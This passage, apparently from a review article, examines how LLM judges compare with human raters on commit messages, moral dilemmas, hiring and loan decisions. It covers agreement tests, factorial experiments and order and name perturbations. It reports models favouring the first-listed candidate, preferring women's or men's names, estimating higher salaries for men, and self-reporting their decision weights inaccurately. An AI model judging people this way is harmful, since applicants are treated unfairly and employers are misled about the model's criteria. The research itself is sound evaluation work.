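The models scored clearly lower than people overall, and the gap was largest where the people were unanimous. The models matched or beat people only on disputed items, where the selection effect makes a lead hard to interpret. On readability, all three models scored between 0.17 and 0.19 overall, compared with 0.40 for a held-out person.

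The rows for high consensus exaggerate the gap, however. For commit messages and summaries, high consensus meant that every rater gave the same score, so the human figure had to be 1. When He and colleagues sorted the items by consensus without using the held-out rater's score, the human figure was 0.93 for what changed and 0.76 for why, though GPT-4 was still significantly worse. The near-zero scores for *why* also make agreement look worse than it was. The raters gave most of these 85 messages similar scores, and with so little variety a few mismatches can bring alpha down to zero, as happened with kappa for the two judges who each refused five pull requests.

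The models were also given prompts that earlier researchers had published for older models, and better prompts might have narrowed the gap. He and colleagues tried two systems that combine several judgements from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. These did about as well as a held-out person on readability but fell well short on commit messages.

For those who need a single number, He and colleagues propose human-ceiling agreement. It is 0 for a judge that picks scores at random, in the proportions people use, and 1 for a judge as close to individual people as they are to one another. Suppose three people score three items: 5, 5 and 5 for the first; 4, 4 and 3 for the second; and 1, 3 and 5 for the third. The measure gives the first item a weight of 2.0 and the second a weight of 0.67. It excludes the third because the people's scores are further from one another than random scores would be from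 them. A model that gives both remaining items a 4 gets 0.60.

Discarding disputed cases suits a data set in which disagreement is mostly error. It would work poorly for ethical dilemmas, where the disputed cases may be the most interesting.

### Could a model take a person's place?

Researchers have proposed several tests for deciding whether a company can replace some of its reviewers with an AI model, a question that an agreement coefficient of 0.6 doesn't settle.

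Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, set 54 models the task of checking 1,994 answers against reference answers, which three trained annotators had also done. They first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average, and 36 models passed. They then placed each model in a group with the three annotators and calculated:

z = (model's average kappa with the people − average kappa between people) / standard deviation of the kappas between people

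A score between −1 and 1 means that the model's agreement with the annotators is typical of their agreement with one another, so its level of agreement would not distinguish it from a person. Twenty-three models met this standard. Four more scored above 1 because they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. Han and colleagues count all 27 as passing, though an observer could in principle identify those four by their unusually high agreement. The other nine models that had passed the correlation test fell short on kappa, so their strong correlations had hidden weaker agreement.

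The cutoff for passing is imprecise because it depends on a standard deviation estimated from only three annotators, who form three pairs. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754. Narrowing the permitted range to half a standard deviation reduces the number of passes to 18, and widening it to 1.96 increases it to 33. The task also had reference answers, and the annotators agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.801, so passing is weak evidence that a model could replace a maintainer or a recruiter.

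The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced, compares the model with each person in turn. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 cases that they have all judged. Suppose three maintainers judge 100 pull requests:

1. Set one maintainer, Ana, aside. On each pull request, see whether her verdict or the model's agrees better with the other two maintainers.
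2. Count the results. Say the model does better on 12 and Ana on 18, and they tie on the other 70, either because they gave the same verdict or because the other two split. Ties count for both, so the model is at least as good as Ana on 82% and she is at least as good as the model on 88%.
3. Subtract an allowance from Ana's figure, because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
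4. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than Ana's reduced figure. Here it is with an allowance of 0.2, but not with 0.1.
5. Repeat this for the other maintainers, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The model in this example passes against Ana despite doing slightly worse than she does. A pass therefore means the model is good enough for its price, and the result depends on an allowance that somebody has to choose. Oddly, the allowance is largest when the model is compared with experts, where mistakes may also do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues set it that way because experts' time is expensive, and they suggest requiring the model to beat more of the people when the stakes are high.

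Researchers tested six models from 2024 on ten data sets. On nine of the data sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. With plain instructions, no model passed on comparing chatbot answers or rating news summaries, but two passed on the summaries after seeing four examples.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority verdict, which no real person does. If maintainers split three to two on every pull request that adds a dependency, a model that always gave the majority's verdict would get a perfect score without ever representing the other two maintainers' view. That may be fine for code, where a project has to make one decision, but less so for ethical dilemmas.

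Models seem inclined to take sides. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave five models questions that divide people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but when they judged between two opposing answers, they usually favoured one, even though they could declare a tie.

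### Results from one task to another

A model may agree well with people on one task and poorly on another. Bavaresco and colleagues showed this in 2024 by testing 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 data sets with more than 70,000 human-judged items. GPT-4o's kappa ranged from 0.84 for judging which of two responses followed an instruction better to −0.24 for judging whether a conversation was safe. On the data sets with graded scores, its rank correlation with people ranged from 0.17 to 0.82.

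Task difficulty explains only part of this. GPT-4o scored 0.72 on judging whether summaries were factually consistent, close to the human baseline of 0.74. On one set of conversations it scored 0.05, while the human baseline was 0.58. The safety results are partly an artefact of the random verdicts that the researchers substituted when some models refused to give their own.

JUDGE-BENCH's human baseline compares individual raters with the combined verdict of all the raters, apparently including their own. If so, this would raise people's scores relative to those of a model measured against the same verdict, as with the 0.81 above.

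Newer models have not removed the variation. Omar and colleagues, who include all three developers of the alternative annotator test, tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. Their version of the test allows different people to judge different cases. For each case, it takes three human verdicts, replaces one at random with the model's, and recalculates alpha. The model passes if disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, rises by no more than a tenth. If three people have an alpha of 0.60, for example, the mixed panel's alpha must exceed 0.56 by enough to allow for sampling error.

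Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 data sets, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness. Models could fail even when people agreed strongly with one another. On a data set about loneliness, three people agreed with an alpha of 0.90, but the panel's alpha fell to 0.61 even with the best model.

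The test has had one useful check against known answers, on photographs with established labels. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed, and all 36 less accurate combinations failed. Judgement-heavy tasks have no known answers to check against. On *Scruples*, a collection of real moral disputes that people posted online, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the panel's alpha from 0.38 to 0.45. The model may have understood the disputes better than a typical annotator, or it may just have sided with the majority more reliably.

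Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the alpha among people is below 0.2. The test's allowance grows as people disagree more, and in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1.

### When models agree with one another

Results carry over poorly from one use of a model to another, so each new use needs fresh human verdicts, which are expensive. Agreement among several models may not be a reliable substitute for them.

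But models can agree because they share a fault. If three models all reward long descriptions, they will agree about which pull requests to accept, and a maintainer who ignores descriptions will agree with none of them. Models have many reasons to share faults, since their developers train them on overlapping text and by similar methods. (Whether their errors are growing more alike is a separate question.)

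Mukherjee and colleagues measured all three kinds of agreement on the same answers, always between individuals:

| Quality rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On linguistic acceptability, the models agreed with one another about as well as the people did, but their agreement with people was little more than half as strong. Someone who saw only the agreement among models might have concluded that the models were as good as a human panel. On a separate set of medical questions, the average kappa was 0.445 between two models and 0.128 between a model and the human verdicts.

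Adding models helps to the extent that their errors differ. Averaging cancels each model's peculiarities, as it does for people, but keeps what the models have in common. Combining all five models raised their correlation with the average of two people from about 0.25 to 0.38 on linguistic acceptability, and from 0.29 to 0.41 on hallucinations. The correlation for a held-out person was 0.43 on linguistic acceptability and 0.44 on hallucinations.

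Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate from these figures that no number of such models would match a person on either quality. That looks too pessimistic for hallucinations, where the averaging formula given earlier implies that about eight models in total would be enough if the additional ones resembled the first five. For linguistic acceptability, the same formula implies that even an unlimited number of models would fall just short of one person. The models agreed with one another almost equally well on both qualities, so only the human scores distinguish the two cases.

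## Finding out which considerations drive a verdict

A model and a recruiter can agree on nearly every applicant even if they use different criteria, as long as applicants who meet one usually meet the other. Suppose a recruiter invites everyone with at least five years' experience, wherever they worked, while a model selects everyone who has worked at a well-known firm, regardless of experience. Most of the usual applicants have both or neither. If the company then starts advertising in a region with few well-known firms, more applicants are likely to have the experience without the well-known employer, and the recruiter and the model will disagree about them.

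| Applicant | Recruiter | Model | Usual 100 applicants | New 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, well-known firm | invites | invites | 45 | 20 |
| Experienced, little-known firm | invites | rejects | 5 | 50 |
| Inexperienced, well-known firm | rejects | invites | 5 | 10 |
| Inexperienced, little-known firm | rejects | rejects | 45 | 20 |

The two agree on 90% of the usual applicants, with a kappa of 0.80. On the new applicants they agree on 40%, and kappa falls just below zero, though both still follow the same rules. A company that had tested the model on past applicants would have had little warning, because the two disagree on only ten in every 100 of them.

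### Pulling the features apart

Researchers can find the difference in advance with a factorial experiment, which varies the features of a case independently:

1. Choose the features and the values each can take.
2. Build cases in which the features no longer go together. With few features, researchers can use every combination (a full factorial design). With many, they take a random sample of the combinations.
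3. Collect verdicts on the same cases from people and from the model.
4. Fit the same regression to both sets of verdicts. In the hiring example it would be: chance of an invitation = baseline + a × experience + b × well-known firm. Each feature is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not, and a and b are the weights. For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often use logistic regression, which keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 1.
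5. Compare the weights, with a confidence interval for each difference between people and the model.

Real judges are less consistent than the two in the example. Suppose recruiters and a model each give 100 verdicts on each kind of applicant, and invite these shares:

| | Both features | Experience only | Well-known firm only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% |
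| Model | 90% | 30% | 70% | 10% |

Experience raises the recruiters' invitation rate from 30% to 90% for applicants from well-known firms and from 10% to 70% for the rest, so its weight is 60 percentage points. Its weight for the model is 20 points. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±8 points for each weight and about ±11 points for the 40-point gap between them, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. These intervals assume 400 independent verdicts each from the recruiters and the model. If ten recruiters gave 40 verdicts each, the intervals should usually be wider, because one recruiter's verdicts tend to resemble one another.

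Inconsistency also shrinks the weights. If an attentive recruiter had weights of 60 and 20 points, a colleague with the same priorities who decided half of the cases by tossing a coin would have weights of 30 and 10. People seem to be less consistent than models, and *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites research in which people became less consistent as they had more things to consider. It therefore makes sense to compare the ratios between weights as well as their sizes.

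### From weights to a profile

The 60 points in the example are an average marginal component effect, which is the change in the chance that a judge chooses an option when one feature changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, calculated nine such effects for each of 75 model configurations to find out whether larger models judge more like people. The dilemmas follow the Moral Machine and vary the age, sex, social status, fitness, species and number of those at risk. They also vary whether those at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and whether the car must swerve to spare them.

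The nine effects make up a profile, and its distance from the human profile is:

distance = √(sum over the nine factors of (model's effect − people's effect)²)

A model that differs from people by 0.1 on each of the nine factors has the same distance, 0.3, as a model that matches them on eight and differs by 0.3 on social status, though many people would find the second model more worrying. Sampling error also adds to the distance, because squared differences can't cancel out. If each of the model's effects has a standard error of 0.04, a model with exactly the human profile will appear to be about 0.12 away from it. The human profile is an average of 40 million decisions, mostly by people in Western countries, and may not describe any one person well. Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has yet established how far a smaller distance means better moral judgement in practice.

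Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, use cosine similarity instead. It is 1 when two sets of weights are in the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. It ignores how strongly a judge holds a preference, so the recruiter who tosses coins has a cosine of 1 with her attentive colleague. This is useful for comparing priorities, but less useful for models like those described earlier that applied people's Moral Machine preferences almost without exception.

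Weller and Barkett compared ten models with an institution, the European Court of Human Rights. They described 1,000 of the court's rulings on the right to a fair trial by 45 yes-or-no features, then fitted the same regression to the court's decisions and to each model's. The cosine similarity between a model's regression weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models with weights closer to the court's also reached its decisions more often, so in this case accuracy was a fair guide to how closely a model's weights matched the court's.

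It was a poor guide in their second test, which used 600 loan applicants from an old German data set, half of them classed as good risks. Five models were right about 44 to 54% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. Although their accuracy was similar, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%. None of the five had weights resembling those in the bank's records. Because the models were so poor at the task, the result may not extend to models that can do it.

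### The Malt study

Hoffmann and colleagues ran a factorial experiment on a model alone, at a scale no panel of recruiters could match. They work for Malt, a European marketplace where companies hire freelancers, and they studied its largest category, web developers in France. All 16 project descriptions offered €400 a day for six months and asked for five years' experience and the same programming tools. The descriptions covered every combination of the recruiter's gender, company size, remote or on-site work, and full-time or part-time work.

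The researchers paired each of these with each of 10,800 invented freelancers, who differed in skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform, working preferences, past employers, education and first name. Each name suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arabic man. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, since superseded, rated the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 for all 172,800 pairings.

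A simple weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in the scores (an R-squared of 0.90). A random forest, a more flexible method that can pick up combinations of attributes, explained 93%. Gemini therefore behaved almost as if it were adding up points. The scores had an average of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Hoffmann and colleagues report the largest effect of each attribute, compared with a European man who has a master's degree and a strong reputation and matches the project in every respect:

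| Change from this candidate | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience (one year) | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.19 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.69 |
| Daily rate off target | −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | −0.50 |
| Mismatch over part-time work | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| Past employer of another size or in another industry | −0.04 to −0.05 each |
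| European woman's name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

Gemini marked freelancers down for charging less than the budget as well as for charging more. In its explanations, it treated a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience, whereas some clients would see a bargain.

The ranking of the attributes depends partly on the values the researchers chose. The 2.25-point penalty is for having one year of experience when the project asks for five. If the least experienced candidates had had four years, reputation might have ranked first.

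The averages for names also hide small effects that offset one another. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for these by adding interaction terms to the regression, which allow an attribute's effect to differ between groups. The penalty for an Arabic name was 0.026 points for an otherwise ideal candidate, and a further 0.068 if he had no reputation on the platform. But Gemini's penalty for inexperience was 0.071 points smaller for men with Arabic names, which left them slightly ahead of equally inexperienced men with European names. Gemini also penalised women less than men for lacking experience or charging too much, and more for charging too little or coming from another industry.

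Hoffmann and colleagues' conclusion that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups seems too strong, because the effects are less than a tenth of a point and even tiny differences can reach statistical significance with 172,800 pairings. Such effects could still determine which of two nearly equal candidates scores higher. When Gemini ranked three freelancers at a time instead of scoring them one by one, names and education had more influence, while experience and reputation had less. In a second occupation, writing web pages designed to rank well in search engines, women's names significantly lowered the average score.

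Hoffmann and colleagues did not test recruiters, so their study does not show whether recruiters would weigh any of this differently. They propose giving recruiters the same profiles, using incentivised résumé rating. Rating every pairing once would take 4,320 recruiters at 40 profiles each, but a random sample of the pairings would be enough to estimate the main weights. A human study of that smaller size is practical. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, to choose between pairs of invented candidates. Giving the same pairs to a model would complete the comparison.

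### A human score, shifted

Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the gap between people and models directly, without fitting two sets of weights and subtracting one from the other. Their method, Bridge, assumes that each piece of work has a hidden score reflecting how good people find it, and that the model's hidden score is a stretched and shifted version of this:

model's score = β × people's score + γ₁ × feature₁ + γ₂ × feature₂ + …

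Here β is how strongly the model responds to whatever people value. Each γ is how much more the model rewards a feature than people do, and a negative γ means the model rewards it less. A higher hidden score makes a better rating more likely. People and the model can have different cutoff scores between ratings, which allows for one being more lenient.

Nobody can observe people's hidden scores, so Maia Polo and colleagues start with the model's. They estimate how likely the model is to give each rating and convert those probabilities into its hidden score, which for a yes-or-no verdict is the logarithm of the odds of a yes. They then look for the values of β, γ and the human cutoffs that best predict the ratings people gave.

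Suppose a model accepts a pull request with probability 0.88, which corresponds to a hidden score of 2.0. Suppose also that earlier human verdicts gave a β of 1 and a γ of 1.5 for long descriptions, and that this pull request has a long description. The estimated human score is then 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the human cutoff is zero, a maintainer would accept the change with a probability of about 0.62.

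The researchers applied Bridge to six LLM judges, all now old, and two public collections of chatbot answers that people had rated. All six judges gave less credit for length than people did. This is surprising because earlier research found that LLM judges favour long answers. Both findings could be true, since a judge can favour long answers less strongly than people do. In that case, removing the judge's preference for length would move its verdicts further from people's. On one of the collections, the judges also gave less credit for creativity and more for bold text than people did.

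Unlike Malt's researchers, Maia Polo and colleagues didn't deliberately vary the features. Longer answers may also have been more thorough, so the γ for length does not show that length caused the gap. The estimates can also be misleading if the equation has the wrong form or omits an important feature.

Bridge can correct a model's verdicts as well as describe them. After the researchers fitted it to between 20 and 320 human ratings, it predicted further ratings better than the models' raw probabilities did. Most of the improvement came from β and the cutoffs, without any features. Much of the disagreement that Bridge could correct apparently came from how the judges used the scale rather than what they valued.

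A model's verdicts can agree better with a reference set without its weights coming closer to the intended ones. Cao and colleagues, who found that models weighed the same qualities differently, estimated each model's weights from its verdicts. The weights were stable when the researchers refitted them on different halves of the data. Replacing each model's weights with ones fitted to a reference set of verdicts raised average agreement with that set from 66.5% to 72.0%. When the researchers instead put the six most important qualities in the prompt as a rubric, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, agreed with the reference more often, but its weights moved further from the target. A company that revised its prompt until the verdicts matched could end up like the employer in the hiring example.

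### What the weights can miss

One recruiter might invite only applicants who have both experience and a well-known employer, while another invites anyone with at least one of the two. In a balanced experiment, both recruiters would have the same average marginal component effects, 50 percentage points for each feature. Their results would differ only in the overall invitation rate, 25% for the first and 75% for the second, which researchers could easily mistake for a difference in leniency. An interaction term would distinguish the two rules, but only if the researchers included it.

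It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* cites research in which weighted sums fitted human judgements well and more complicated formulas added little. But a good fit does not show that people add things up. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films and fitted several decision rules to each person's choices. A plain weighted sum was the best description for only 40% of people. The others took shortcuts, such as basing the choice on a single attribute.

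A weighted sum can also fit badly. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four LLM judges to compare chatbot answers on five criteria and then give an overall verdict. A weighted sum of the judge's own ratings on the criteria left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it answered without reasoning first. Formulas with curves and interactions explained only a few percentage points more. The rest must have been noise, considerations outside the five criteria, or something too complicated for these formulas to capture. The ratings on different criteria were also so closely correlated that it would have been hard to tell which criterion mattered, as with experience and well-known firms.

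Researchers can measure the weight only of features they thought to include. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed ratings of chatbot answers by 1,396 people who had first said how much seven qualities, including factuality and safety, mattered to them. Features the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and the wording of refusals, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the seven qualities. Similarly, Weller and Barkett's 45 features could identify the violation in only 71% of random pairs of rulings in which one found a violation and the other did not. The court's profile therefore leaves out much of what influenced its rulings, and a model's cosine of 0.84 measures its similarity to the court only on the features included.

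Another drawback of factorial experiments is that they produce strange cases. About 90% of the real developers in Malt's category have men's names, but a third of the invented ones had women's names, and some were beginners with an excellent reputation who charged well over the budget. An average effect gives these rare combinations as much weight as common ones. This matters little when interactions are small, as they were for Gemini, but the average would badly misdescribe the recruiter who insists on both features. Researchers can instead weight each combination by how often it occurs among real applicants, but this doesn't address the gap between survey answers and real decisions that Forster and Neugebauer found among German employers.

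### Stated reasons and fitted weights

Asking a model what it considers important would take much less work than having it judge thousands of cases. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate the answers are in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom gave random weights to the attributes of the options. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in ceiling height and four other attributes. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. The researchers then estimated weights from the models' new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models to report the weights they had used.

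The reported and fitted weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions without the training that instilled preferences could not guess the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models had learned something about their own choices. On decisions for which the researchers had not instilled any preferences, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40. A correlation of 0.46 leaves nearly four-fifths of the variation in the fitted weights unexplained, which is too much for an employer to rely on the model's reports. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations for these decisions to 0.71 and 0.70.

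The models may be retrieving stored facts about their preferences instead of observing their own decision-making. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the training could have given them such facts. An employer might not care how a model produces an accurate report, but stored facts could go out of date if further training changed how the model chooses.

People's reports are imperfect too. Morris and colleagues compared the weights people reported with those fitted to their choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 for homes, but only 0.57 for films. So a recruiter's account of her priorities is not a safe substitute for fitted weights either.

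Some of the apparent gap can come from how researchers measure the qualities that people name. In the study by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, people who said a quality mattered to them did not give higher ratings to answers that scored well on a text measure of it. But they favoured answers from models that other participants had found strong on that quality. Specific requests matched ratings more closely than general priorities did. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments rewarded length less in their ratings.

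In the loan applications, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled an applicant's foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. That status had a share of 0.15 in the model's fitted weights, slightly more than the 0.13 in the bank's records, so the label was not obviously wrong. After Weller and Barkett described the bank's weights to the model, the share fell to 0.03. An auditor who read only the labels could have concluded that the model relied heavily on foreign-worker status when, with those instructions, it hardly used it.

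## Changing details that should not matter

A perturbation test is narrower than a factorial experiment. The researcher changes one detail that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two job applications, keeps everything else the same, and counts how many verdicts change. The test needs no human verdicts because it compares the judge's own verdicts before and after the change.

Almost everyone would agree that an applicant's place on a list should not matter, but people disagree about other details, such as whether an AI wrote the code under review or whether the harm in an ethical dilemma came from an act or a failure to act. Whoever is responsible for the decisions, such as the employer or the software project, should therefore decide which details are irrelevant before testing starts. Otherwise it is too easy to call a detail relevant or irrelevant because it changed the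 model's judgment.

Researchers should also give people the same test before calling a flaw peculiar to models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict in any of 21 LLM judges, despite such judges' reputation for favouring long answers. But the attorneys in JudgmentBench apparently relied heavily on length. The tasks and measures differ too much to show that people are more swayed by length, but a preference for long answers doesn't seem to be peculiar to models.

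Researchers can show a model the same two applicants in both orders, because it won't remember the first version in a new conversation. A recruiter who sees the pair reversed an hour later will probably recognise them, so researchers can instead show each order to a different half of the recruiters. This measures the average effect of order but doesn't show which verdicts a particular recruiter would have reversed.

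### Swapping the order

Position bias is the tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, researchers ask a model which of two options is better, then ask again in a new conversation with the options in reverse order. The model should choose the same option both times. If it instead chooses the same position both times, its two answers contradict each other.

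A judge can do this often and still look fairly accurate. Suppose maintainers have decided which pull request is better in each of 100 pairs. A model recognises the better one in 60 pairs and takes whichever comes first in the other 40. If the order is random, the better one comes first in about 20 of those 40, so the model agrees with the maintainers on 80 pairs. Reversing the order would change 40 of its verdicts. In general:

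agreement = (1 − share decided by position) × agreement on the rest + share decided by position × 0.5

The same model would score 100% on a data set that always listed the better change first and 60% on one that always listed it second. RewardBench, a public data set for testing judges, always lists the preferred answer first, so Norman and colleagues shuffled the order before using it.

A real judge in the same study resembled the invented one. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, matched human preferences between chatbot answers 81% of the time, excluding ties, and was extremely repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges: the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 19 percentage points. An employer who checked only accuracy and repeatability would have missed this bias. Newer and larger models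 were generally less biased, though not uniformly. The difference was under half a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 points for GPT-5.4.

A net figure like this can miss reversed verdicts, so researchers should count reversals as well. A judge that always takes the first option in half of the pairs and always takes the second in the other half has no net bias, but swapping the order reverses every verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges that had to pick a winner reversed their verdicts on between 24% and 53% of 1,200 pairs. Some reversals happen by chance, since a judge that tossed a coin would reverse half of its verdicts without favouring either position. Researchers therefore also need to repeat the original order to separate the effect of order from ordinary variation. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) acknowledges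 that its own rankings cannot separate the two without such repeats.

The order of the options affects the verdict most when they are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey. The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This doubles the number of model calls and won't necessarily bring the verdicts closer to people's. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a related bias, in which the order of the possible scores in a rubric affects the score a model gives. Averaging over balanced orders improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 combinations of model and data set, and made no clear difference in the other four.

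*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models, all now old, on pairs of CVs. Language models had written the CVs and job descriptions for 70 occupations. Each tested model chose the better of two candidates for a job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then chose again with the names swapped. Because every CV appeared under both names, a model that ignored gender would have chosen women half the time.

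The models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions, and all 22 chose women more often than men. The order of the candidates had roughly twice the effect. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of them significantly favoured that position. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for all the men and "Candidate B" for all the women, the models still chose A 52.3% of the time. The gap between men and women disappeared once men and women got each label equally often.

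When the models rated one CV at a time from 1 to 10, women's advantage was negligible, at 0.09 standard deviations. Rozado suggests that direct comparison exposes biases that separate ratings hide. Those biases may be smaller than this suggests, because these CVs were deliberately close in quality, and a preference too small to change a score can still decide a forced choice between similar candidates. The effects would probably be smaller among typical applications, though finalists for a job are often closely matched too. Rozado tested no recruiters, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have favoured women, or the first CV, less than the models did.

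### Scores, yes-or-no answers and rankings

Asking a model to rate résumés and asking it to choose between them gave different results, so an employer needs to know which format to use. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six formats using changes that *should* affect the verdict. For each of 14 jobs in India, from backend engineer to hospital manager, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications. The researchers made 14 variants of each by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, making 210 résumés in all.

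Fifteen experts in these fields checked pairs of résumés, and 79.6% of their 186 judgements matched the order the researchers intended. The experts could see the edits highlighted, which probably made agreement easier, but in about a fifth of their judgements they still disagreed with the researchers about what mattered.

Four models judged each résumé 20 times in each single-résumé format. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which each model's average verdict moved in the right direction after the largest changes.

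| Model | Three required removed: yes or no | Score 1–5 | Score 0–100 | Three preferred added: yes or no | Score 1–5 | Score 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

The 0–100 scale did best, but the measure is biased towards it. Any change in the right direction counts as a success, however small, so random changes in the average score would succeed for about half of the jobs. The additions are also an unfair test of the yes-or-no format, because a résumé that already passes every time can't do better.

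The failures after removals are more serious. MiniMax-M3 shortlisted the backend engineer every time, even when the résumé showed no evidence of three required skills, including databases and automated testing. Its average score for the résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5, so the model evidently responded to the missing skills, but an employer who asked only for a yes or no would not have seen the drop.

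An employer who uses scores still has to choose a cutoff, and the right one depends on the model. The cutoff that best separated a model's own acceptances from its rejections was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MiniMax-M3 would therefore usually accept a candidate it scored at 60, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro would usually reject a candidate it gave the same score.

The fourth format was a checklist, on which the model marked each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but they detected only some of the removed ones, from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Recruiters can find such errors more easily with a checklist because they can compare each entry with the résumé.

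In the last two formats, the models chose between two résumés or ranked four. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it was shown second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it was shown first, although they could also declare a tie. The researchers showed the set of four résumés in all 24 possible orders, and the strongest was most likely to be ranked best when it was shown last.

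In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to choose the same news summary in 908 cases after the order was swapped. It chose the second position both times in 794 of those cases and the first position both times in only one. Rozado found the opposite, so the direction of the bias seems to vary with the model and the task. An employer therefore can't correct for position with a fixed bonus for whoever comes first or last. Comparisons may still be the best format for some work, as they were for the legal answers in *JudgmentBench*, but the employer should run each one in both orders.

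Judging candidates one at a time doesn't remove order effects either, because the order of words within a description can also affect the rating. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) reports an experiment with pairs of candidates described by the same adjectives in a different order. In 59% of pairs, Google's Gemini gave a higher rating to the candidate whose faults were listed first. It gave a higher rating to the one whose virtues were listed first in only 1.5%.

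### Names and the cues that come with them

In a name-substitution audit, researchers put different names on the same application, as Forster and Neugebauer did with German employers. Roy and colleagues tried 80 names on each résumé. They compared surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes with other Indian surnames, and found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting. They also tested first names associated with five ethnic groups in the United States. Three of the four models showed no significant differences between groups, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 significant differences. It gave one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Roy and colleagues summarize their results as "little or no bias", which fits the other three models better than Nemotron-3-Ultra.

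In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that all five models they tested gave men a higher average salary estimate than women. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Each model estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness. Men's average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher across the ten combinations of model and role.

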